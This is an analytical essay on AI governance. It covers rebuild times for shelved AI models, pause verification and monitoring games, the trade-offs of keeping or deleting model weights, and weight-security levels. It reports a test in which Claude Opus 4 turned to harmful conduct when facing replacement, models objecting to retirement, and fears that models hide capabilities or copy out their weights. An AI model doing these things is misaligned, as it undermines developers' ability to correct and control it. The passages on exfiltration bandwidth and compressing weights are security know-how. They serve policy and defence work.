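The rebuild took 150 days: 20 to prepare, 83 for the base run with its interruptions, 40 for post-training and 7 for the test. Repairs to the training environments took 30 days and ran alongside this work. The following results after a year assume that interruptions shrink in proportion to the run.

| Efficiency gain over the year | Base training | Whole rebuild |
|---|---|---|
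| None | 18 days | 88 days |
| 3 times | 6 days | 77 days |
| 6 times | 3 days | 77 days |
| 16 times | 1 day | 77 days |
| 60 times | 7 hours | 77 days |

The rebuild time is now shorter than the 90-day response time, so it fails the test. It stops shrinking at 77 days, because the base model is ready before the engineers have repaired the training environments. The disagreement between 3 and 60 times a year therefore makes no difference for this developer, but it matters a great deal for someone with few chips, whose base run is still the longest step.

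The estimate expires well before the year is over. If compute and efficiency grow steadily at these rates, the rebuild after y years takes

67 + 83 ÷ 12^y days

as long as the base run remains on the longest chain. This falls to 90 days after about six months. If the developer gets no more chips and only efficiency improves, it takes 14 months. An estimate should therefore state the date on which it will fall below the response time, together with the growth rates behind that date.

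AI help with research could shorten the other steps. AI agents already repair old code fairly well, but halving the repair time to 15 days would save only 3 days, because the base model would not be ready until day 27. To get the rebuild much below 77 days, agents would have to speed up post-training. If they also cut that from 40 days to 20, the rebuild would take 54 days.

Lost staff and decayed tools make a rebuild slower. If the whole team has left and new people need 150 days to learn the recipe, the rebuild a year later takes about 204 days, more than the original 150 despite the faster training. A growing company seldom loses everyone that quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites growth in AI companies' headcount of roughly 140% a year since the release of ChatGPT. At that rate, if nobody left, the people who were there when the company shelved the system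 would make up 42% of the staff a year later, but just as many of them could help with a rebuild.

Tools matter more as training gets faster. Suppose a year of neglect doubles the time needed to repair the training environments, from 30 days to 60. This would not have lengthened the rebuild in the original example, because the base run took longer than the repairs. A year later, it raises the rebuild time from 77 days to 107, which passes again. Outsiders shouldn't count on the extra 30 days, though, because the company can maintain its tools for other models, or repair them before it decides to rebuild, without running the shelved system.

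### How Gan derives the shrinking window

A rebuild from a complete recipe repeats a known calculation, so its training time falls in proportion to the available compute. Extra chips speed up new research less. Gan calculates how quickly the time for research shrinks while two rival countries observe a pause.

He assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months, even during the pause, and that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. For a given level of AI capability, the pace therefore doubles every 12 months, so after t months it is 2^(t/12) times the starting pace.

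Take two countries of equal capability, and suppose that one would gain a decisive lead by making the progress that 12 months of full-speed work would have produced at the start of the pause. Adding up the pace over those 12 months gives

(12 ÷ ln 2) × (2 − 1) = 17.3

months of work at the starting pace. If the country starts secretly at month d of the pause instead and works for τ months, it does

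(12 ÷ ln 2) × 2^(d/12) × (2^(τ/12) − 1)

months of work. More capable models also speed up research in Gan's model, but the pause has frozen capability, so the late programme passes through the same levels as the early one and the effect cancels. Setting the two amounts equal gives

τ = 12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12))

The rebuild time τ is 12 months at the start of the pause, 12 × log₂(1.5) = 7.0 months after one year, and 12 × log₂(1.25) = 3.9 months after two. Although the pace doubles in the first year, τ falls by less than half because a shorter programme benefits less from growth while it runs.

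In Gan's main example, one country is six months behind and makes part of its progress by copying the leader. Copying does not get faster as compute grows, so the follower's catch-up time falls more slowly.

| Month of the pause | Time for equals to gain a 12-month advance | Time for the follower to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 6 | 9.3 months | 10.3 months |
| 12 | 7.0 months | 8.6 months |
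| 18 | 5.2 months | 7.1 months |
| 24 | 3.9 months | 5.7 months |

These times are the response windows. The visible gap between the countries stays the same, so a government that watched only the gap would think it had as much time as before. A fixed standard for inspectors fails for the same reason. Detection within ten months is good enough at the start, but if the follower cheats at month 12, it will overtake the leader before the inspectors report.

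### The agreement game

Gan then asks how long both countries would still want the agreement. He gives each outcome a value in arbitrary units. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country advances secretly while its rival keeps waiting, the first gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6.

Inspectors turn up proof of cheating at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. If the response window is w months, they catch a cheater in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then restarts its own programme, and the cheater ends up with the 1.0 of a race. Obeying is at least as good as cheating when

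2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw)

which simplifies to mw ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) = 0.383. A shorter window therefore needs more monitoring.

Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 that it gains by pausing instead of racing. So m can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556. Combining the two limits gives the shortest window at which an agreement is possible:

w = 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months

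The follower's catch-up time falls to this value at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to either side. The variations below show that the same critical window gives a different date when the countries are equal.

| What changes | Last month in which an agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
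| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can never start |
| Restarting takes the leader two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month advance is decisive | 12.4 |
| Both also carry out the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

Nearly all the inputs are assumptions. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the growth of compute, the return on research, the cost of monitoring and the values of the outcomes, and he writes that there is no evidence to guide his choice of two quantities behind those values. When he replaces his mild risks of catastrophe with the scenario's much higher ones, the leader at first prefers to keep waiting even after catching a cheater, so its threat to restart is not credible. An agreement then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

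Deterrence is also a weaker goal than prevention. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters the follower would catch it in time in only 32% of cases. This is enough to make a country that judges its chances correctly prefer to obey, but a government that misjudged them and broke the pause anyway would probably succeed. To catch 95% of attempts within a 12-month window, inspectors would need to average 0.25 findings a month, about four and a half times the rate either country is willing to pay for.

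### What carries over to a single developer

Gan models rival countries that do new research, so neither the 12-month window nor its rate of decline applies to a developer restoring a shelved system. The developer is repeating its own work and doesn't need to copy anyone. Its retraining time falls faster than Gan's windows because the amount of computation is fixed, but its keyholders and tests may take as long as ever.

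Gan's game also differs from the case of a government regulating a developer. A country can refuse to join an agreement, so Gan limits monitoring to what both sides will pay for. A government can impose inspections on a company within its borders and order the work to stop if it finds a breach, whereas the leader in Gan's game can only resume racing. The month-18.9 limit therefore has no counterpart for a regulated developer, though it would be more relevant if the developer's own government were secretly helping it rebuild.

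The link between the window and the amount of monitoring does carry over, since it depends only on the chance of noticing something in time. In the running example, the government needs 60 days to decide and act. If the rebuild takes 150 days, inspectors have 90 days to detect it. If evidence turns up at random, they catch 95% of attempts when it takes an average of 30 days to appear. A year later, the rebuild takes 77 days and inspectors have only 17, so evidence has to appear within about 6 days on average for them to catch the same share. The rebuild time has roughly halved, but inspectors have to detect the work about five times as fast because the government still needs 60 days to respond.

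### Setting a pause by its breakout time

A proposal from September 2026, written shortly before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, would use such a time to decide what a pause permits. It would set the limit so that a skilled team with ample resources would need at least two to three years to get from the best permitted systems to gravely dangerous ones. An AI counts as dangerous if it can improve its successors without human help, or if it can help someone attack people with a biological weapon. Most other plans for a pause would freeze AI at its current level, ban a list of dangerous abilities or limit the number of chips.

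The argument for setting the limit this way is that AI speeds up AI research. If the last fifth of the way to a dangerous system goes faster than the fifth before it, a model that is harmless in itself may leave too little warning. The design is based on the one-year breakout time in the nuclear deal with Iran. The proposal asks for more than a year because nobody can estimate AI progress as well as uranium enrichment. If the true time were a third of the estimate, an estimate of three years would still give governments a year to act, but an estimate of one year would give them only four months.

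It argues for deleting existing weights because its author thinks the best systems of September 2026 are only one to two years from improving themselves, so permitting them would leave a margin shorter than the target. It suggests destroying the weights of at least GPT-6, Mythos and Fable 5.1. This would also set other companies back, since many of them train their own models on the outputs of the leading ones. Limiting chips could have a similar effect, so a treaty might permit a stronger model if it also allowed each company less hardware.

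Published weights limit what deletion can achieve, because the author estimates that the best open models are six to eight months behind the leading closed ones. If these figures are right, deleting every closed model ahead of the open ones would raise the breakout time from 12–24 months to 18–32 months, which meets the two-year target only on the more hopeful assumptions. Developers would also still have the recipe after deletion, and the one in the earlier example could retrain its model in 150 days. Governments would therefore have to restrict chips as well to reach the target.

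The margin would also shrink if chips continued to accumulate. Under Gan's assumptions about growth, after the first year of a pause, a breakout time that started at three years falls to 26 months, and after 34 months it is less than a year. One that started at two years falls below a year after 19 months. The proposal lets the authority in charge lower the limit to compensate, for instance by ordering that the strongest permitted model be destroyed after someone leaks a more efficient training method. Governments and companies would probably resist such orders, because they would take away systems that people had been using legally.

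The time needed to build an AI that improves itself without human help is harder to measure than the time needed to rebuild a shelved system, which its developer has already built once and can rehearse building again. Nobody has yet built a self-improving AI of this kind, so the time can only be forecast, and forecasters differ by years. A target of several years allows for some of this uncertainty, but setting the target doesn't show that a particular set of permitted models meets it.

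### Actors that start without a data centre

Better algorithms do not directly shorten the time it takes to build a data centre. Finke imagines that a country outside an international agreement has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and is starting to build a site for them. Because the record construction time is around four months, he recommends that a member give four months' notice before it withdraws, so that the others can stay ahead of the newcomer. That is fairly short for a treaty, since roughly seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had a longer notice period.

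An actor that also lacks chips would need at least four months, because it has to obtain the hardware and then train the model as well. That is already longer than the 90-day response time in the example, and large construction sites are relatively easy to notice. However, this minimum applies only to an actor that needs a site of that size and can't rent one. For the largest runs, the 12 months planned for the quickest gigawatt-scale site may be a better guide. If efficiency triples in a year, the same run needs a third of the computing power, and a smaller building may be quicker to put up and easier to overlook.

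Chips can also change hands unnoticed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of the country's total. The estimate shows that enough chips for frontier training can get past a ban, although evading export controls is a different task from hiding chips from on-site inspectors.

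### How long a secret project would take

The sharpest disagreement about hidden chips concerns AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. In its recommended course, Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down and delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from around 2030 to 2040. They keep building data centres under supervision but hold back improvements in algorithms. *AI 2040* argues that governments can guard chips more easily than they can stop ideas from spreading.

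Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the project's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The project also estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, according to a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the project's list of questions for further study.

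In one branch of the scenario, a secret Chinese project with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s doesn't reach superintelligence until around 2044. The pause begins about a year before a race would have produced superintelligence, and Plan A makes research public, so the project can use nearly every new idea. A reader asked why one year of work should then take it more than ten. The reply was that the project has far too little compute. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, and AI research gets about half of them, 200 times as many as the secret project has.

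Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, which makes the reply plausible. Under that assumption, a project with 1/200 of the compute would work at 1/√200, or about 1/14, of the pace, and would need roughly 14 years to make one year of progress. With 1.5 million H100s, it would need about 8 years.

But this holds only if efficiency stands still. Suppose it rises by a factor of g each year and the secret project gets the full benefit. After y years its pace is √(g^y ÷ 200), and it completes one year's worth of progress after Y years, where

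(g^(Y/2) − 1) ÷ (½ ln g) = √200

The answer is about 4 years with g = 3 and about 2 years with g = 16. This estimate is rough because it holds the number of hidden chips constant and ignores any help from better AI models. Still, the scenario's long delay appears to depend at least as much on how well governments hold back algorithms as on how many chips they find.

Critics of Plan A challenge that dependence on two grounds. One reader of *AI 2040* expects researchers to discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Limits on large data centres would then achieve little, so the reader would restrict the spread of research itself. A defender answered that the plan already includes substantial efforts to slow algorithmic progress. Tom Davidson, another critic, worries about the new data centres. He calls them "dry tinder", according to *Additional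 research for Plan A*, because a government could quickly use them for the forbidden research if the deal collapsed. The project's team says it had different intuitions about secret projects and remains very uncertain.

A variant of the plan would limit chips instead and accept that algorithms will improve. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be easier to enforce, and a commenter on *AI 2040* guesses that it could often gain 15 to 30 years. But each hidden chip would become more useful every year. Today, a secret cluster of 20,000 chips would need 723 days for the base run in the retraining example. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the same cluster would need only 80 days after two years.

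## Choosing between keeping and destroying

If rebuilding a system gets faster every year, deleting its weights delays its return by less every year. In the retraining example, a developer that keeps the weights can restart the system in about a day, while one that deletes them needs 150 days, so deletion adds about 149 days of delay. A year later, when retraining takes 77 days, deletion adds about 76.

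A short rebuild time also reduces what a developer loses by deleting a model, because it can soon rebuild the capability if it regrets the deletion. The rebuild time therefore indicates how much the decision matters, but the developer needs other arguments to decide what to do. The benefit of deletion can also disappear before the loss does. If outsiders need 90 days to stop a rebuild, and a year after the deletion a rebuild would take less time than that, they would be too late even though the developer had given up the model.

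### Reasons to keep the weights

Researchers who want to know why a system became dangerous can learn more from its weights than from records of its behaviour. With the weights, they can run tests that nobody had thought of when the developer shelved the system, and check whether a proposed repair works. Retraining produces different weights and may not reproduce a rare fault. Destroying the originals is therefore a permanent loss to researchers, even if the developer could rebuild the system in a week. But a study eventually ends, so it justifies keeping the weights for a few years, not forever.

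A dangerous model can also help with defence, for example by finding software flaws that companies could repair before attackers have a similar model. If the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, defenders have roughly 120 days before anyone can download a comparable system. A developer that deleted its model and needed 150 days to retrain it would miss that period, whereas one that could retrain in a week would lose little of it. But defenders have to run the model, so this supports limited use rather than just storing it. They may also be able to use a different model.

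Keeping the weights lets a developer use the system again if a pause collapses. Anthropic allowed for something similar in the first version of its safety policy, in 2023. The company said it could imagine substantially loosening its own restrictions, after consulting governments, if, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent.

The value of this insurance depends on how far behind the rival is. In Gan's main example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause. A developer that had deleted only its weights and could retrain in 150 days would keep its lead if it learned of the breach within about seven months. If it had also erased its recipe, it might need as long as the first build took, 490 days in the earlier example, in which case the rival would overtake it.

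### Anthropic's promise and duties to the model

A developer may also owe something to the model itself. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) lists this as the most speculative of four reasons for keeping weights. Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, and retirement might affect them. The other reasons are that some users value particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, and some models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means but resorted to harmful conduct when testers left it no other option.

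On 4 November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models that Anthropic uses significantly inside the company after that date. Anthropic interviews models when it retires them and records their preferences, but does not promise to follow them. It called the commitment a small, low-cost first step, since the expense lies in serving old models to the public. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the commitment for going beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

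The promise contains no exception for models that turn out to be dangerous. It also does not cover checkpoints, base models or finished models that never see significant use. This could matter for new systems, because the promise covers a model held back from general release only if Anthropic's own staff use it enough. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

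Retirement normally ends public access to a model while the company keeps the weights, as The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* explains. Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying subscribers, and to programmers on request. It made no similar promise for other models in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The general commitment still stood in August 2026, when Anthropic also said in *Model deprecations*, its list of current and retired models, that it hoped to make past models publicly available again.

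Some critics think storage does too little for the models. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay written on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) argues that many older Claude models strongly object to being taken out of service. Newer ones object less, which Starlight suspects is an unhealthy adaptation to how Anthropic treats them. But training shapes what a model says about its own retirement, so its statements are weak evidence of what it wants. Anthropic also calls its retirement interviews imperfect, because the setting can bias the answers.

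In the comments on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, one reader suggested restarting old models occasionally. Another expected this to cost almost as much as running them continuously. Someone replied that a monthly run needs very little computing power, unless engineers have trouble reinstalling the old software. Restarts would show whether the stored files still work, but each one would put the model back into use.

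If there is a duty to preserve a model, retraining can't fulfil it, because the result would be a different model. But the duty doesn't require keeping the model quick to restart, because an encrypted copy that takes a year to unlock preserves it as well as one that staff can start tomorrow.

### Häggström's objection and the case for destroying

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, accepts most of Anthropic's reasons. In *On model weight preservation*, he rejects only the one about models that resist replacement. He argues that if people have to choose a policy to avoid provoking an AI, they should never have built and deployed it.

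His main objection is that Anthropic might discover a danger only after release. Developers test a model before release, but a capable model may hide what it can do, and users have often found new abilities months after a launch. Häggström imagines Anthropic learning that a model already in use is extremely good at designing biological weapons, breaking into computers or improving itself. The company would have to shut it down at once, and he writes that its data centres ought to have "sprinkler systems filled with gasoline". Keeping the weights could then be reckless, because an outsider might steal them or an AI might copy them out. Since he finds this situation plausible, he concludes that Anthropic should not have made the promise.

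A reader replied that the company could store such a model offline in a maximum-security facility, let safety researchers study it for a time, and set a date for permanent deletion. Another proposed keeping it in isolation, as laboratories do with smallpox, because researchers may need to examine a misaligned model to learn how it came about. Häggström agreed that this might sometimes make sense, but he objected to deciding in advance, since a promise to preserve every model would distort the decision when the danger became known. This part of his objection is hard to answer, but Anthropic could meet it by making an exception for dangerous models and still keep nearly all the others.

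The risk of theft is the strongest reason to delete the weights, because it applies even if the developer could rebuild the system quickly. A thief who takes the weights skips the training, and may have far fewer chips than the developer. In the retraining example, someone with the recipe and 20,000 chips would need 723 days for the base run. Deletion forces that person to do the run, even if the developer could repeat it in a few days.

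The risk of theft also builds up over time. A hypothetical 2% chance each year becomes 18% over ten years. But a stolen model gives the thief less of an advantage as training methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, the base run that the thief avoids becomes two thirds shorter each year. Assuming that the chance of theft stays constant and the harm is proportional to the time saved, two thirds of the expected harm falls in the first year, and an expiry date five years away would prevent less than 1% of the total. A developer that intends to delete a model to prevent theft should therefore do so early, although that is also when researchers most want it.

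A developer that stores a model's weights also faces pressure to use them. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days because users complained, and Anthropic kept Opus 3 available partly because people were fond of it. Neither model was dangerous, but a company that is losing customers, or a government in a crisis, would have stronger motives to bring a model back. If the weights have been deleted and retraining takes 150 days, staff and regulators have time to object and the crisis may pass, but deletion adds little delay if retraining takes only three days.

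Uncertainty about how dangerous the model is can be a reason to delete it or to keep it. If the model is more dangerous than the tests suggest, storing it is riskier than the developer thinks. But it may also be safer, and deleting it would then destroy something valuable for no reason. A developer that keeps the weights can still delete them later, though this won't remove any copies someone else has made in the meantime.

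| Argument | If retraining takes days | If retraining takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Keep for study | The exact model is lost anyway | The exact model is lost anyway |
| Keep for defence | Deletion costs defenders a few days | Attackers may have the ability first |
| Keep as insurance | The developer can soon resume | A rival may take the lead |
| Keep as a duty to the model | A retrained model is a different one | A retrained model is a different one |
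| Delete because of theft | Still useful against a thief with few chips | Useful against almost any thief |
| Delete because of pressure to use it | Little time for second thoughts | The crisis may pass first |
| Delete because the danger is uncertain | The same danger can soon return | Others have time to study the risk and prepare |

### What Anthropic's scaling policy provided

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, from September 2023, covered the situation that Häggström describes. It distinguished the risks of using a model from the risks of "merely possessing" one. If a model passed a danger threshold during training before the company was ready, staff had to lock down access to the weights immediately. The chief executive, the head of information security and others would then decide whether the danger "merits deletion of the weights". A model also counted as dangerous if further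 training at less than 1% of the original cost could make it dangerous, so training it to refuse requests would not exempt it from the rule.

By version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), this option had become a duty to delete weights that the company could not protect. The company would first try a temporary measure, such as moving the weights to a purpose-built isolated network, and it expected deletion to be rare.

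In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every released model, which conflicted with its existing rule to delete any it could not secure. Both promises stood for 112 days, until version 3.0 replaced the old policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic did not explain in either text which promise would take priority.

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* removed the conflict by dropping the duty to delete model weights, and version 3.4 (July 2026) contains no provision for deleting them. Anthropic justifies the rewrite by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world might become less safe. This is a reason not to promise to pause unilaterally, but it doesn't explain why a company should stop promising to delete a particular model that it can't protect, since it could delete that model and continue developing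 others.

Anthropic can still choose to delete a model. It clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to take measures such as pausing development even when the policy does not require them. However, deleting a released model would now break the preservation promise.

### Deletion orders in the United States

Regulators have forced companies to delete models, though not because the models were dangerous. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has treated models trained on improperly obtained data as a gain that a company should not keep. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to destroy the data and any algorithms or equations derived even partly from it.

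Everalbum, a photo storage company, settled with the FTC in 2021 after using customers' pictures to develop face recognition. It had to delete the pictures of people who had closed their accounts, the numerical descriptions of faces it had computed without proper consent, and the models it had trained. In 2022 the diet company WW had to destroy algorithms built with data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, agreed in 2023 to delete the images from its face recognition system and anything developed from them, and to tell outside firms to do the same. It also accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance.

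These orders covered the data, the intermediate results and the products derived from them, as well as the weights. A similar order for a shelved AI system would have to cover its stored outputs and any models distilled from it, or the developer could use those to restore much of the capability.

But the orders left companies with their staff and their general know-how. Everalbum, by then called Paravision, said it had already launched a newer model that used none of its app users' data, so losing the old ones probably did it little harm. Rite Aid's order was stricter because it also banned the activity. Stopping a developer that can retrain within weeks requires a ban of this kind, since deletion alone would not delay it for long. The FTC also had an easier decision than a regulator of dangerous AI, because it only had to establish where the data came from, not how much harm a model could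 do.

### Smallpox

Governments have argued for decades about whether to destroy the last samples of smallpox. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The last known death, two years earlier, followed an infection at a medical school in Birmingham, England. Laboratories then destroyed their samples or handed them over after the declaration. By 1984 only two declared stocks remained, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow. Russia later moved the Moscow stock to a research centre in Siberia.

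Experts advising the WHO recommended destroying both stocks of the smallpox virus. They set a deadline at the end of 1993, which governments moved to 1995 and then to 1999. That year the US Institute of Medicine concluded that scientists would need the live virus to develop antiviral drugs, and the United States supported keeping it. The World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member states vote, allowed the stocks to remain until 2002 at the latest. In 2002 it extended the permission for research without setting a new date, and it did not set one when it debated the question again in 2011 and 2014.

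Those who wanted to keep the virus could eventually cite the smallpox drugs that the United States approved in 2018 and 2021. Donald Henderson, who had led the eradication campaign, wanted the stocks destroyed. He thought a universal ban would put anyone later found with the virus plainly in the wrong. A temporary exception can also become permanent, as happened here when each extension had a research purpose and the stocks outlasted several of those purposes.

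Smallpox virus also existed outside the two official stocks. In 2014 staff found forgotten vials from the 1950s in a storage room near Washington, and some still contained live virus. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, said that the Soviet Union, one of the two official keepers, had produced large quantities of smallpox as a weapon. A developer's declaration that it holds a single locked copy deserves the same caution, especially because files are much easier to copy than viruses.

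The argument over destroying smallpox stocks changed when a Canadian team led by David Evans, seeking a better vaccine, made horsepox from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is related to smallpox but not known to harm people. The work reportedly took about half a year and cost around $100,000, and the team published it in 2018. WHO advisers had already concluded in 2015 that someone could recreate smallpox, so the risk of its return could never be zero. The horsepox work was in effect a rebuild trial, and it suggested that a skilled laboratory might recreate smallpox in months, whereas people had once expected destruction to be nearly permanent.

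The result shortened the expected time to rebuild the virus, which weakened both the case for destroying the stocks and the case for keeping them as insurance. Those who wanted to keep the stocks argued that destroying them no longer protected anyone, and that the world needed better drugs because the virus might come back. Their opponents replied that if scientists could recreate the virus, they no longer had to store it for future research.

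It also moved attention from the vials to the means of making the virus. WHO rules restrict how much of the smallpox genome other laboratories may hold, and many companies that sell DNA screen their orders. The equivalent for AI would be controlling the recipe and the chips once deleting weights no longer delays a rebuild by much. This may be easier for AI, since the smallpox genome is public while the recipes for the best AI systems are mostly secret. But AI training gets cheaper every year and other developers may reach the same capability on their own, whereas smallpox will not return unless someone releases or recreates it.

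### Reserve weapons as a deterrent

States might also keep a capability in reserve to discourage others from restoring theirs. Schell (1984), in *The Abolition*, proposed this for nuclear weapons. Nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to build a bomb, and he wanted to use it as a safeguard. States would dismantle all their nuclear weapons but remain ready to build new ones. A country that broke the agreement would know that its victims could rearm and strike back, so it would gain little by cheating. Schell would also have allowed defences against a small secret arsenal. Retaliation would take weeks instead of minutes, giving leaders time to correct a mistake.

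Mazarr (1995), in *Virtual Nuclear Arsenals*, wanted the nuclear powers to take their weapons apart and store the components under inspection. They could then reassemble the weapons much sooner than a country that had to start again from materials and designs. For AI, this would be like storing a model's weights in a vault, whereas Schell's proposal would be like keeping the recipe for training it.

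Schelling (2009), in *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?*, thought that countries would be dangerously nervous in a world without these weapons. Perhaps a dozen would have plans to rearm very quickly, which they would practise, and would choose targets among their rivals' nuclear facilities. In a crisis, each would fear that another had already begun to rearm. The first to finish could threaten the others or destroy their factories before they caught up.

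His objection depends on how much the countries' rebuild times differ, as well as on how long they are. Suppose two AI developers have the same recipe, but one has 200,000 chips and the other has 100,000. If both keep their weights, each can have its system running again in about a day, and neither gains much of a lead. If both delete them, the larger developer needs 150 days to rebuild and the smaller about 233, assuming that only the base run slows down. Deletion gives outsiders more time to intervene, but if they fail, it also gives the larger developer an 83-day lead.

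The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in several ways, and most of them make an AI reserve less stable. A country can use a rebuilt bomb to retaliate directly against an attacker, whereas restoring a dangerous AI mainly puts a developer back in a race. The threat to restart may also not be credible, as in Gan's model. The first developer to restore a model might use many copies of it to break into a rival's computers or speed up its own research, so both sides have a stronger reason to start early.

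Deterrence also requires each side to know what the other holds. Inspectors can count warhead components and see whether anyone has assembled them. With a model, they can check that a particular copy is locked away, but they can't easily check that no other copy is running elsewhere. Hidden backups have one stabilising effect, which is that a rival can't remove the reserve by attacking a single vault. But the rival could still attack the data centres, and a developer without enough working chips can't use its saved weights.

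## Setting the conditions for holding a capability in reserve

A developer that decides to keep a dangerous model has to protect it from thieves, from dishonest or careless staff, and from its own managers, who may want it back in a few years. The checklist below gives seven conditions for doing so. An inspector can run most of the tests on a harmless dummy file that the developer protects the same way as the real weights.

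| Condition | Reason | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights resist theft by a named class of attacker | A thief with the weights skips the training | Outside experts with staff passwords try to steal the dummy | They succeed, or the developer can't name the attacker it planned for |
| No one person can restore the system | An attacker would have to bribe or deceive only that person | One keyholder tries to open the dummy alone | The attempt works, or an administrator can override the lock |
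| The weights are stored away from running machines | Staff can start a model on a live server with one command | An inspector traces every cable and looks for AI chips nearby | A network connection, or chips that could run the model |
| Every access appears in a log with its purpose | Occasional study can turn into regular use | An auditor opens the store unannounced and looks for the entry | A missing entry, or many entries with a vague purpose |
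| The rebuild time exceeds the response time with a margin | Outsiders have to act before the system works again | A restart drill, and a separate exercise for the responders | Someone finds a quicker route, or the estimate has expired |
| Restoration requires a safety case first | People in a hurry overlook dangers | Reviewers receive a trial application with a planted flaw | They approve it, or the applicants choose the reviewers |
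| The arrangement lapses at a review date | Temporary exceptions tend to outlast their reasons | The keyholders let the dummy's term run out | Someone can still open it, or renews the term without new evidence |

A developer can't make up for failing one condition by doing better on another. A vault is useless if a researcher has left an old copy on a different server. The developer and its inspectors should also agree in advance how to respond to each sign of failure. For example, they could agree to close the store if a log entry is missing and keep it closed until someone explains why. Otherwise the people who approved the reserve will interpret the evidence against it, and they have a motive to explain it away.

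### Naming the attacker

The first condition needs a scale for attackers. The American research organisation RAND proposed one in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), after interviewing 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. The scale has five security levels, each of which includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the rules for weights |
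|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Only some staff have access, and a log records it |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stay on servers, encrypted, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Weights stay in a few central places, and at most 20 people can copy them |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Cables limit yearly output to about 5% of the weights' size |
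| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The network is completely isolated, and at most 50 gigabytes leave it each month |

RAND counts 38 ways to steal model weights, including hacking, bribery, extortion, tampering by suppliers, armed break-ins and finding a less secure copy. It also notes at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

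Limits on output work because weights are large. An attacker who controls a server with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy two terabytes in about 27 minutes. If the cable lets out only 5% of that amount a year, the same theft takes 20 years. But RAND warns that a thief can store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 and still have a model that works well, which shrinks the copy to 500 gigabytes and the theft to five years. SL5 allows 50 gigabytes a month, or 600 gigabytes a year, which is more than the whole compressed copy. Several people have to approve everything that leaves, but a stored model's allowance should be zero, since nobody needs its outputs.

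A shelved model is also easier to protect than a product because the developer can disconnect it completely. In 2024, RAND thought it infeasible to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with standard methods, and wrote that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible". Much of the difficulty came from models having to answer customers online, so a developer may reach a higher security level for a shelved model than for its products. The developer still has to guard against insiders and burglars. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

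*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), begins to set out what SL5 requires. It describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, and calls for windowless, shielded rooms in which at least two cleared people are always present. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Some of the measures, such as new buildings and more secure chips, take years to prepare, so a company that shelves a dangerous model today can't put them in place immediately. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5 sooner.

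The companies seem to be behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a blog post, puts their security at roughly SL3. It also repeats a report that an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through a contractor's access. Using a model without permission is a smaller breach than copying its weights, but the incident shows that an outside supplier can be the weak point.

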